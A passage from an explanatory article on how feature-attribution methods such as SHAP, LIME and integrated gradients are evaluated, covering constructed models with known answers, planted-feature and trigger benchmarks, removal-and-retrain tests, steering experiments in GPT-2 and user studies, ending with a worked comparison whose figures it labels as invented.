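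The researchers graded each map by F1, which here combines the share of the credit that falls on relevant pixels with the share of the relevant area that the credit covers. The pass mark was 0.5.

| Method | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Ignoring plus and minus signs | Counting signs |
| LIME | With two ways of dividing the image into segments | With a third way |
| Integrated gradients | With the true background as baseline | With a black baseline |
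| Occlusion | With the true background as baseline | With a black baseline |
| Grad-CAM | On positive pixels, the only ones tested | – |

The true background was a very dark grey, so a small error in the baseline was enough to make two methods fail. On an ordinary photograph, nobody knows what the true baseline is, or whether there is one.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also used their network to grade removal tests. They built a second version that behaves unpredictably when it meets a colour outside its design, as trained networks often do with unfamiliar inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods by three removal tests and compared each ranking with the one from the known answers. These are the Spearman correlations:

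| Test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network reacts to them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion (adds top-ranked pixels first) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion (removes top-ranked pixels first) | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (compares summed scores with the change in output) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Unfamiliar inputs made every test worse and made insertion useless. The second version also casts doubt on whether the failures with a black baseline are errors by the attribution method. If a network reacts to black, background pixels do contribute to the difference between its output for the picture and its output for a black image, and a method that credits them has calculated that difference correctly.

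AttributionLab covers only image networks without attention layers. For transformers, the compiler Tracr translates short programs into model weights. InterpBench instead trains small transformers so that their internal parts follow a chosen algorithm, which produces more natural weights but a less exact guarantee that the model follows the algorithm. Both mainly provide known answers about what internal components do, so they suit tests of activation patching better than tests of scores for input words.

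### Models that are sums of known terms

A less artificial option is a model that adds up separate terms, such as x₁ + exp(x₄) + x₄/x₁. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) take the value of each term as its true contribution. They generated 2,000 formulas of this kind and also trained additive models, including neural networks, on real data.

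Terms that involve several features raise the old problem of dividing credit. Carmichael and Scheirer avoid it by comparing the sum of a method's scores for those features with the term. For max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4·x₃ at (1, 0.9, 1), the scores for x₁ and x₂ should add up to 1. The Shapley value (0.55 and 0.45) and integrated gradients (1 and 0) both pass, and leave-one-out (0.1 and 0) fails. But scores of 100 and −99 would also pass, so the comparison doesn't test how a method divides a joint effect.

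On the real data, they measured error as the cosine distance between a method's contributions and the true ones, where 0 means that the two lists are proportional:

| Data and model | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, additive curves | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston housing, neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS, additive curves | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
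| COMPAS, neural network | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| Credit applications, additive curves | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| Credit applications, neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

MAPLE fits a local linear model, as LIME does, and partial dependence averages the model's output while holding one feature fixed.

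SHAP is almost bound to score best. In a sum of terms, a feature's exact Shapley value is its own term minus that term's average over the data. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back before scoring. This is fair, but it means exact Shapley values would score perfectly. SHAP's errors in the table therefore come from estimation, and they are very small. LIME's errors come partly from defining a contribution differently. If a term is x² and x is 3, the term contributes 9, but a linear model fitted very close to that point has a slope of 6 and gives a contribution of 6 × 3 = 18.

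SHAPR, which estimates the conditional version of the Shapley value, had errors of 0.111 to 0.209 on the three models where they report it. This surprised them, but the same reasoning explains it, because even a perfect calculation of that version can differ from the terms of the sum.

### Coefficients or contributions?

For the simple linear model f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 5), the coefficients are (2, 1) and the contributions to the sum are (2, 5). As in the earlier investment example, the gradient returns the coefficients and gradient × input returns the contributions. Whichever list serves as the reference, the method that returns it gets a perfect score and the other ranks the features in the wrong order. If x₁ averages 0 and x₂ averages 4.5, SHAP's scores are (2, 0.5), which match neither list.

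Several benchmarks have used coefficients as the correct answer for LIME and SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer call this inappropriate, because SHAP reports contributions and LIME's coefficients apply to rescaled data. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, object that coefficients are the same for every input, so a benchmark based on them rewards methods that give every record the same explanation. Contributions don't have this fault because they change with the input; at (4, 1), they would be (8, 1).

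They are more broadly concerned with what statisticians call Rashomon sets, groups of models that predict about equally well but may work differently. Someone choosing between such models needs explanations that show the differences. For example, they compare a linear model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 to a similar one with 0.5 and 0.3. Six common measures of agreement with the coefficients use only the order of the features, their signs, or which ones rank highest, so an explanation gets the same score for both models.

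This example is a problem for those six measures more than for coefficients. The two lists of coefficients differ, and a measure that used their sizes would detect the difference. The objection is much stronger when the reference comes from the data instead of the model. Image benchmarks often treat the outline of an object as the correct explanation for any network that recognises it. If one network identifies a bird by its beak and another by the branch it sits on, explanations of both are graded against the same outline, which is wrong for at least one of them.

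### Networks trained on a planted feature

Many benchmarks control only the data. Researchers plant a feature that predicts the label, train a network in the usual way, and expect attribution methods to highlight the feature. This test is valid only if the network relies on the planted feature, and a network can learn to predict the label from other features instead.

Adebayo and colleagues, for example, published a dataset of dogs and birds in 2020 in which the background always matched the animal. They found that a network could classify the images from the background alone and took the background to be the correct explanation. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a model on that dataset and found that it was highly accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone, and with both. A method that highlighted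 the dog might therefore have been right but scored as wrong. Cutting out the animal doesn't settle which part the model used either, because a dog-shaped hole in the background shows that there was a dog. Zhang, Li and colleagues found a similar problem in their own dataset. Their network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects near the edge, although the objects in the centre were meant to matter too.

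Zhou and colleagues solve this by destroying the competing information. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict them. They then altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring the edges. A network that ignores the alteration should be right about half the time, and its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images is less than 1 in 10⁴³, so a network that reaches 95% must be using the alteration. In unaltered images, the reference includes the area where the alteration would have been, because a network can also learn from its absence.

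They trained 100 networks, of which 70% exceeded 95% accuracy, and expected nearly all the credit to fall inside the altered area. None of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of the credit in an area that covered 40% of the image on average, so a random map would have placed 40% there.

The expectation of nearly 100% is a little too strict, since accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. Suppose a network's output is 10m + b, where m is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and b is a response to the bird that varies between −4 and 4. The sign of the output always follows the watermark, so the accuracy is perfect. But if b is 4, the output is 14, and a correct explanation attributes 4/14 of it, or 29%, to the bird. Random labels do little to make a network learn such responses, but it may learn some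 by memorising training images. Some of SHAP's missing 31% may therefore not be error.

The guarantee weakens when the original photographs keep some information about the labels. If 80% of the labels stay as they were, an accuracy above 80% shows that the network uses the alteration, but not how much of the credit the alteration deserves. Zhou and colleagues set a standard for these cases by applying the Shapley value to the network's accuracy. For a perfect classifier, it gives the alteration at least 70% of the credit. This standard again depends on a particular definition of attribution.

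They tested attention the same way, using beer reviews with random labels. In reviews labeled positive, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the", and in those labeled negative, to "a". The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used these words. Yet they received only 8.6% of the attention while making up 7.9% of the text. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%. This is strong evidence against reading attention weights as scores for words. It doesn't show that the weights misrepresent the network's internal workings, because the network was a BiLSTM, which mixes information across words.

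Models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone did much better, and nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. But when Zhou and colleagues made the articles informative in only one half of each review, some of these models also selected articles from the uninformative half.

### Networks with a planted trigger

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, retrained image classifiers so that adding a pattern, the trigger, to an image switches the output to a chosen class. Security researchers call this a backdoor, and it is used here only to give the output a known cause. Each test image has one copy with the trigger and one without. An attribution method explains the switched output, and the researchers replace the pixels it ranks highest with the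 corresponding pixels from the clean copy. If the method has found the trigger, the network should return to the original class.

The two copies differ only in the trigger, so the trigger causes the whole change in output. The replacement pixels also come from a real picture, so the test images are more natural than pictures with grey or black holes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but does not remove it.

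They compared nine methods, all based on gradients or on the network's internal feature maps, on three image datasets. Methods from the gradient and integrated-gradients families generally did better than Grad-CAM and a similar method. The gradient family did best on CIFAR-10, while the integrated-gradients family did best on traffic signs and was more consistent across the datasets. Making the trigger more visible didn't make it easier for the methods to locate.

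The results also depended on how the researchers used each method. For instance, gradient methods did better when the researchers ignored the sign of the scores, and Grad-CAM did better when it explained probabilities instead of the raw outputs behind them. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for each family on the same benchmark they then used to compare the families. This gives every method a fair chance on the benchmark, but a user with default settings may see a different ranking.

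One of their measures is the share of the trigger's pixels that a method finds. This is harder to interpret than the return to the original class, because nobody knows which parts of the trigger the network learned. If half of the trigger is enough to switch the output, a method that highlights only that half may be describing the network accurately.

### A feature the model needs but the label doesn't

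Suppose a model computes the weight of honey in a jar as f = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is the weight of the full jar and x₂ is the weight of the same jar when empty. If the full jar weighs 700 g and the empty jar 300 g, the answer is 400 g. Assume that the amount of honey people put in a jar doesn't depend on the jar's weight, so x₂ alone doesn't help predict that amount. Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and integrated gradients, all with a baseline of zero, give x₁ a score of 700 and x₂ a score of −300. Is −300 the wrong score for a feature that is uninformative on its own?

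A feature like x₂ is a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relationship with the label but improves the prediction by cancelling unwanted variation in another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, give an equivalent example and a more realistic one in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure tends to vary with age, so a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. They report that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, LRP and gradient methods all assign importance to suppressors.

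Haufe and colleagues count this as an error because people use attribution to learn which features are related to the outcome. A scientist looking for causes of the disease could waste years studying age. An auditor who sees a high score for a protected attribute might conclude that the model discriminates based on it, when the model is actually removing that attribute's influence from another feature. They also object to removal tests, which the credit would pass because the model predicts worse without x₂.

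Someone who wants explanations to be faithful to the model would answer that the model uses the jar's weight, x₂. If a clerk types 200 g instead of 300 g, the model's answer rises by 100 g, and a score of zero would not reflect this. Haufe and colleagues reply that in reality x₂ can't change alone, because a heavier jar raises both weights and leaves the answer the same. This is true of jars, but a typing error or broken sensor can change x₂ alone.

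The score of −300 correctly describes what the model does, as the defender of faithfulness says, but Haufe and colleagues are right that it is not evidence of a link between the jar and the honey. A benchmark that penalises methods for crediting suppressors therefore tests whether they find features related to the label. This is useful for science but can conflict with faithfulness.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built such a benchmark in *XAI-TRIS*. Its 64 × 64 pixel images contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background, and the pixels of the shapes are the reference. In the simplest task, the network classifies images by which shape is present. In others, the shapes move and rotate, or the class depends on the combination of a T and an L. Some backgrounds are pure noise, in which neighbouring pixels are unrelated. Others are smoothed noise, in which a background pixel carries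 information about the noise hidden under the shape and can act as a suppressor.

They tested 16 attribution methods on three kinds of network and found that no method was best overall. Most methods did worse when the background was smoothed noise. On those backgrounds, a simple edge-detecting filter beat nearly all the methods when the shapes moved and rotated, and when the class depended on the combination.

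The filter doesn't use the network, so it would produce the same map for any network, including an untrained one. If the attribution methods are meant to find the shapes, the filter's success counts against them. Its success also shows that a map can do well on this benchmark without explaining anything about the model.

The networks probably did use the smoothed background. In the simplest task, they were 88–90% accurate on pure noise and almost 100% accurate on smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter there. They likely used nearby background pixels to cancel the noise. If so, some of the credit that the benchmark counts as false accurately reflected what the networks did. Clark and colleagues recognise the opposite problem, that a network may use only part of a shape. One of their measures doesn't penalise a method for leaving out the rest, but it still counts all credit to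 the background as wrong.

### From constructed models to ordinary ones

Users want to know whether a method will work on a network that nobody designed. Zhang, Li and colleagues define a method as faithful for a class of models if it reaches the pass mark on every model in the class. No number of passes can prove that a method is faithful in this sense, though a single failure disproves it.

Failures can also mislead, because a constructed model may be difficult in ways that ordinary models are not. In AttributionLab, each colour detector's response peaks sharply at exactly the right value, so the gradient at a matching pixel is undefined and the software returns a value set by convention. A method that depends on that gradient could fail here and still do reasonably well on a trained network. AttributionLab also tests the methods on a trained VGG-16 and reports some of the same behaviour,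 such as DeepSHAP giving opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour. This evidence is at most suggestive, because there are no known answers for VGG-16.

Carmichael and Scheirer argue that a method that does poorly on additive models shouldn't be expected to do well on ordinary networks, which have more and larger interactions. This is sensible, since every method they tested got worse as interactions increased. It is much riskier to infer that a method that does well on additive models will also do well on ordinary networks. SHAP was almost perfect on their tabular data, but the gradient-based version that Zhou and colleagues applied to bird photographs assigned nearly a third of its attribution outside the altered area.

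Results are more likely to carry over when the constructed model closely resembles the real one. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers, before explaining the actual model, train similar models that are guaranteed to use certain known features and check that the chosen method highlights them. A hospital worried about watermarks on its X-rays could plant watermarks in its own images and train the same kind of network on them. If the method misses the planted watermark, its failure to highlight watermarks in the real model is very weak evidence that the model doesn't use them.

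However, developers can plant only the artefacts they think of, and these may be the ones that are easy to find. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, SHAP gave more credit to watermarks with larger text, although the networks could also use small watermarks. People can spot large watermarks without SHAP by looking at the images.

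## What can be checked on a model whose workings are unknown?

Developers eventually have to test explanations on the model they use. Even without knowing the correct attributions, they can check predictions that follow from the scores, such as what the model will output when a feature is removed or the input is new. They can also check whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one.

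### Removing features and training again

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with the unnatural inputs that removal tests create. For a text classifier, it works as follows:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the words in every training and test text.
2. Replace the top 10% of words in each text with a blank marker.
3. Train a new model on the altered texts and measure its accuracy on the altered test texts.
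4. Repeat with 20% of the words, then 30%, and so on up to 90%.
5. Do the same with words chosen at random.

Each new model is trained on text with blanks, so blanks are no longer unusual inputs. If accuracy falls further than it does when random words are blanked, the words the method selected carry information about the label.

If accuracy doesn't fall further, the result is ambiguous. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the model relies on "great" and the method correctly ranks that word first. Once "great" is removed, a new model can learn the sentiment from "liked", and accuracy stays high although the method was right. The paper's version, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the scores with each newly trained model before removing more words. The second model relies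 on "liked", so a good method will rank that word first, and the next round will remove it.

The Recursive ROAR study compared attention, the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on eight datasets, using a BiLSTM with attention and RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer. No method was consistently best, and the results depended on both the dataset and the model. Integrated gradients needed 50 gradient calculations per text and rarely did well enough to justify the extra computation. On the diabetes notes, which repeat a lot of information, the gradient passed Recursive ROAR but not ordinary ROAR.

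Retraining takes a lot of computation and adds noise. On one artificial question-answering task, the BiLSTM's accuracy with no words removed averaged 68% over five training runs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 77%. A modest difference between two attribution methods would be hard to detect on that task.

A more serious objection is that the retrained model may use different features from the original. Suppose feature A alone predicts the label 90% of the time, feature B alone predicts it 80% of the time, and the model under test uses only B. A correct explanation names B, but if we remove B and retrain, the new model can use A and reach 90%. If a wrong explanation names A and we remove that instead, the new model has only B and reaches 80%. ROAR therefore gives the wrong explanation a better score. The example is extreme, because training usually finds the better feature.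 But ROAR measures which features are useful for the task, and those may not be the ones the model under test uses.

Recursive ROAR moves even further from the original model, because after the first round it computes its scores on retrained models. A good result supports choosing an attribution method for models of that kind, but it is much weaker evidence that the method correctly explains one particular model.

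### Clues in the shape of the gap

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the new model can learn from the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this with mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

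I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side is the information about the class that a retrained classifier can learn from the altered image. The test is meant to measure only I(x′; C | M), the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. I(M; C) is the information in the mask itself, and I(M; C | x′) is the part of this information that the altered image doesn't reveal.

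Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, with both equally likely, so the class has 1 bit of entropy. A perfect attribution method marks the object, and the test covers it in grey. The remaining background reveals nothing about the side, so I(x′; C | M) is 0. The position of the grey patch reveals the side, so I(M; C) is 1, and the patch is visible in the covered picture, so I(M; C | x′) is 0. The covered picture therefore still carries 1 bit about the class. A retrained classifier can be right every time, so the removed pixels wrongly appear not to matter.

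If a test removes the least important pixels first, high accuracy counts in the method's favour, so the same leak raises the method's score. This helps explain why the ranking of methods can change with the order of removal. Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills the gaps with noisy values that make the mask's outline hard to detect. The rankings from the two removal orders then became much more consistent. Skipping the retraining did not significantly change the results, and it reduced the computation by up to 99%.

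ROAD still assumes that the filling hides the mask and is natural enough for the original network. Rong and colleagues acknowledge that no filling can hide the mask completely if both the mask and the remaining pixels depend on the class. The rankings could also be consistent and still be wrong. On text, the mask in Recursive ROAR could also leak information about the class, since the blank markers show exactly which words are missing.

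### Predicting the effects of steering

A harder test is to predict the effect of a change that the attribution method didn't use to calculate its scores. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tried this inside GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters.

Their features came from a sparse autoencoder. At each layer, a language model represents each position in a text as a long list of numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

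h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a pattern, aᵢ is how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. Most of the aᵢ are zero for any given text. Researchers call the patterns features and hope each one corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone. This autoencoder had 32,768 features.

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers (probes) to judge from these features whether a film-review sentence was positive. One was linear and 76% accurate, and the other was a small neural network and 74% accurate. They used the attribution methods to explain the probes' outputs and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences. They then steered GPT-2 itself by raising one feature at a time by an amount scaled to its usual strength, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

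The table gives the rank correlations between scores and steering effects for 116 features. "Importance" compares only their sizes, while "direction" also includes their signs. Bold figures remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Probe | Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input (identical) | **0.256** | −0.054 |
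| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.096 | **0.410** |
| Neural network | SHAP | **0.279** | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | **0.278** | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP weakly predicted the size of steering's effects and did not predict their direction. On the neural-network probe, the three attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than any of them correlated with the effects of steering. Anyone who graded SHAP by its 0.62 correlation with integrated gradients would have greatly overestimated how well both methods predicted those effects.

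The failure on direction has a likely explanation that has little to do with how SHAP treats a single sentence. For the linear probe, the average SHAP score of feature j is

wⱼ · (average of feature j in the 2,000 sentences − its average in 100 background sentences)

where wⱼ is the probe's weight. Both sets of sentences are random samples from the same collection, so the difference in brackets is mostly chance. If the weight is 2 and the averages are 0.50 and 0.52, the score is −0.04. Another background sample might average 0.48, which would make the score +0.04, although steering the feature would have the same effect as before. The weights don't have this problem, which is probably why they predicted direction and SHAP didn't.

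Scores for single sentences did slightly better. When Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off features that were active in a sentence, the correlation between the direction of the effect and that sentence's SHAP scores was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the network.

Another problem is that SHAP explained a probe, while the experiment steered GPT-2, which may not use a feature that the probe relies on. Even a perfect explanation of the probe could therefore predict the effects of steering badly. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this setup deliberately because they wanted to understand GPT-2, but it means that poor predictions could be due to either SHAP or the probe.

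The positive results were also fragile. When the researchers steered every position in the text instead of only the last, SHAP's importance correlation on the neural-network probe fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. When they repeated the experiment with random draws of 20 features, no result remained significant after the correction.

They also ran a check with known edits, which other studies could usefully copy. They added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences and deleted the only emotional word from others. GPT-2's preference moved the expected way for 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions, so the measure of the output worked reasonably well. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 at distinguishing the features that an addition had changed from other features, but only 0.52 for deletions.

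### Did training cover the altered states?

Steering may put a model into states that it never met in training, just as deleting words can. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose that such interventions shouldn't count. By their definition, an attribution is faithful for a given family of interventions if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that

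| observed change in output − change predicted from the scores | ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The second, validity, is that training covered the altered states. If a model learned by filling in randomly blanked words, for example, then blanking out a word is a fair test of it. Edits to its internal features have to stay within the range of values that occurred in training.

This proposed definition avoids the main objection to ROAR, because the model that learns to handle blanks is also the model under test. It would also disqualify many tests on existing language models, which never saw blanks in training. The proposal comes from Guide Labs and suits the company's own model, Steerling-8B, which learned from blanked text, but unnatural inputs are a real problem regardless.

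Validity doesn't prevent circularity, however. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues use leave-one-out scores, which define a word's score as the change in the output when the word is replaced with a blank. By definition, these scores perfectly predict the effect of blanking one word. But when either of two words is enough for the verdict, they wrongly predict that blanking both will change nothing. A useful test must therefore include interventions other than those that define the scores.

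Coverage can also be partial. A model trained on reviews with words blanked out at random may rarely have seen one with every emotional word missing, which is what a removal test tends to produce.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

Another approach is to hide the model and try to reproduce its outputs from the explanations. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, do this for models that use tables of data:

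1. Explain the model's outputs for the training records.
2. For each feature, plot its score against its value and average the scores within 20 bins to get a curve.
3. For a new record, read each feature's effect off its curve, add up the effects, and add a constant.
4. Compare these sums with the model's actual outputs on records that the explanations never covered.

Only the constant is fitted. The result is an R², which is 1 if the sums reproduce the model's outputs perfectly, 0 if they do only as well as always predicting the average output, and negative if they do worse.

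Selbæk and Hammer tested four methods on 13 real datasets with four kinds of model. Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects produce curves directly, the latter by adding up the average effects of small changes in a feature. As a control, the researchers scrambled each curve, keeping the same effects but attaching them to the wrong feature values.

| Method | R² with intact curves | R² with scrambled curves |
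|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 |

The test guards against explanations that fit only the cases they were made for. Leaving the sum unfitted also prevents a second model from filling in what the explanations lack. Selbæk and Hammer describe an alternative that would fail on this point, which is to predict a new output by averaging the SHAP totals of nearby records. SHAP scores always add up to the model's output minus a constant, so this only averages the model's own outputs, and invented scores with the same totals would do equally well.

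A good result still depends heavily on the data. The researchers also built curves from the model's average output at each feature value, without any attribution method. With one coefficient fitted per curve, these curves reached an average R² of 0.78, only slightly below SHAP (0.82) and partial dependence (0.81).

Partial dependence should win this test when features are independent, because Selbæk and Hammer prove that the sum of its curves is then the best possible sum of one-feature curves. It did beat SHAP on all five artificial datasets with independent features, though by only 0.005 on average. On the real data, where features are related, SHAP beat it on 12 of the 13 datasets.

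A sum of separate curves can't capture interactions. If f = x₁ · x₂, and the features are independent and average zero, each feature's exact Shapley value is x₁x₂/2. At any given value of x₁, these values average zero over x₂, and the same holds with the features swapped. Both curves are therefore flat, and the R² is 0 even though the explanations are exact.

Like AXE, the test can give a perfect score to an explanation that credits a feature the model never uses, if that feature always equals one the model does use.

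Scrambled explanations can also be used to test other metrics. Infidelity ranked the intact explanation above the scrambled one in only 35% of comparisons, although it usually detected damage from random noise. Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few features ranked the intact one higher even less often, in 28% and 29% of comparisons. The reconstruction test did so in 99.5%, and an older measure, faithfulness correlation, in 99.8%. The researchers damaged curves, and their own reconstruction test is built on curves, so the comparison may slightly favour it.

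### Do explanations help people decide?

An explanation can pass all these tests and still be of no use to the person reading it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested usefulness with eight variants of the Shapley value that treat absent features differently. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values. They decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

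No variant reliably improved accuracy compared with no explanation, but three raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 49% to 58%. The researchers warn of automation bias, in which people trust a system more without making better decisions.

The study can't rule out a modest benefit. For the variant with the best accuracy, the odds of a correct decision were 1.19 times those without an explanation, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. The study also tested only one screen design, and most participants don't review fraud for a living.

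Usefulness differs from faithfulness because it also depends on the model, the task and what the reader already knows. Suppose a model flags a payment because it was made at 3 a.m. A faithful explanation will identify the time as the reason, but an analyst who can already see the time learns nothing about whether the payment is fraudulent. An unfaithful explanation can also be useful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, people could take highlighted punctuation as a sign that an answer was wrong.

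In this study, setting absent features to zero gave the best average result on a deletion test of faithfulness, but people rated those explanations the least clear of the eight. A company should therefore measure decisions if it wants to improve them, but it needs to test the model if it has to state accurately why the model rejected somebody.

### A worked comparison of two methods

Suppose a company has a text classifier that flags urgent customer complaints. It wants to highlight three words in each flagged complaint and has to choose between LIME and integrated gradients. It could proceed as follows:

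1. State the claim. Here it is that replacing the three highlighted words with other plausible words will lower the model's probability of "urgent". The better method is the one that produces the larger fall.
2. Choose a test that neither method optimises. LIME deletes random sets of words, and integrated gradients moves the whole input towards a baseline. Neither tries out plausible replacements.
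3. Fix the removal rule in advance. Before seeing any results, the company writes down which language model will supply the replacements, how many it will try per complaint, and the settings of both methods. It tunes those settings on complaints that it won't use in the test.
4. Include random and simple baselines. The company also tests random words, the rarest words in each complaint, and the words that leave-one-out ranks highest. A search for the most effective set of three words shows how large the fall could be.
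5. Vary the test and report any reversals. The company repeats it with six words, and with deletion instead of replacement.

The results might look like this. The figures are invented and show the average fall in the probability of "urgent", in percentage points.

| How the words were chosen | Replace three | Replace six | Delete three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 31 | 42 | 27 |
| LIME | 27 | 46 | 34 |
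| Leave-one-out | 29 | 40 | 33 |
| Rarest words | 19 | 30 | 20 |
| Random words | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Search | 39 | 58 | 45 |

Integrated gradients beats LIME by 4 points on the planned test. The company should calculate a confidence interval for this difference across complaints. If the interval runs from 1 to 7 points, chance is an unlikely explanation. But picking the rarest words, which doesn't involve the model, achieves 19 of the 31 points, and leave-one-out comes within 2 points of integrated gradients.

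LIME does better than integrated gradients on both of the other tests. LIME works by deleting words, which makes its lead on deletion unsurprising but doesn't explain its lead when the company replaces six words. The company can say that integrated gradients is better than LIME at finding three words whose replacement changes this classifier's output. If it later decides to highlight six words, these results favour LIME.
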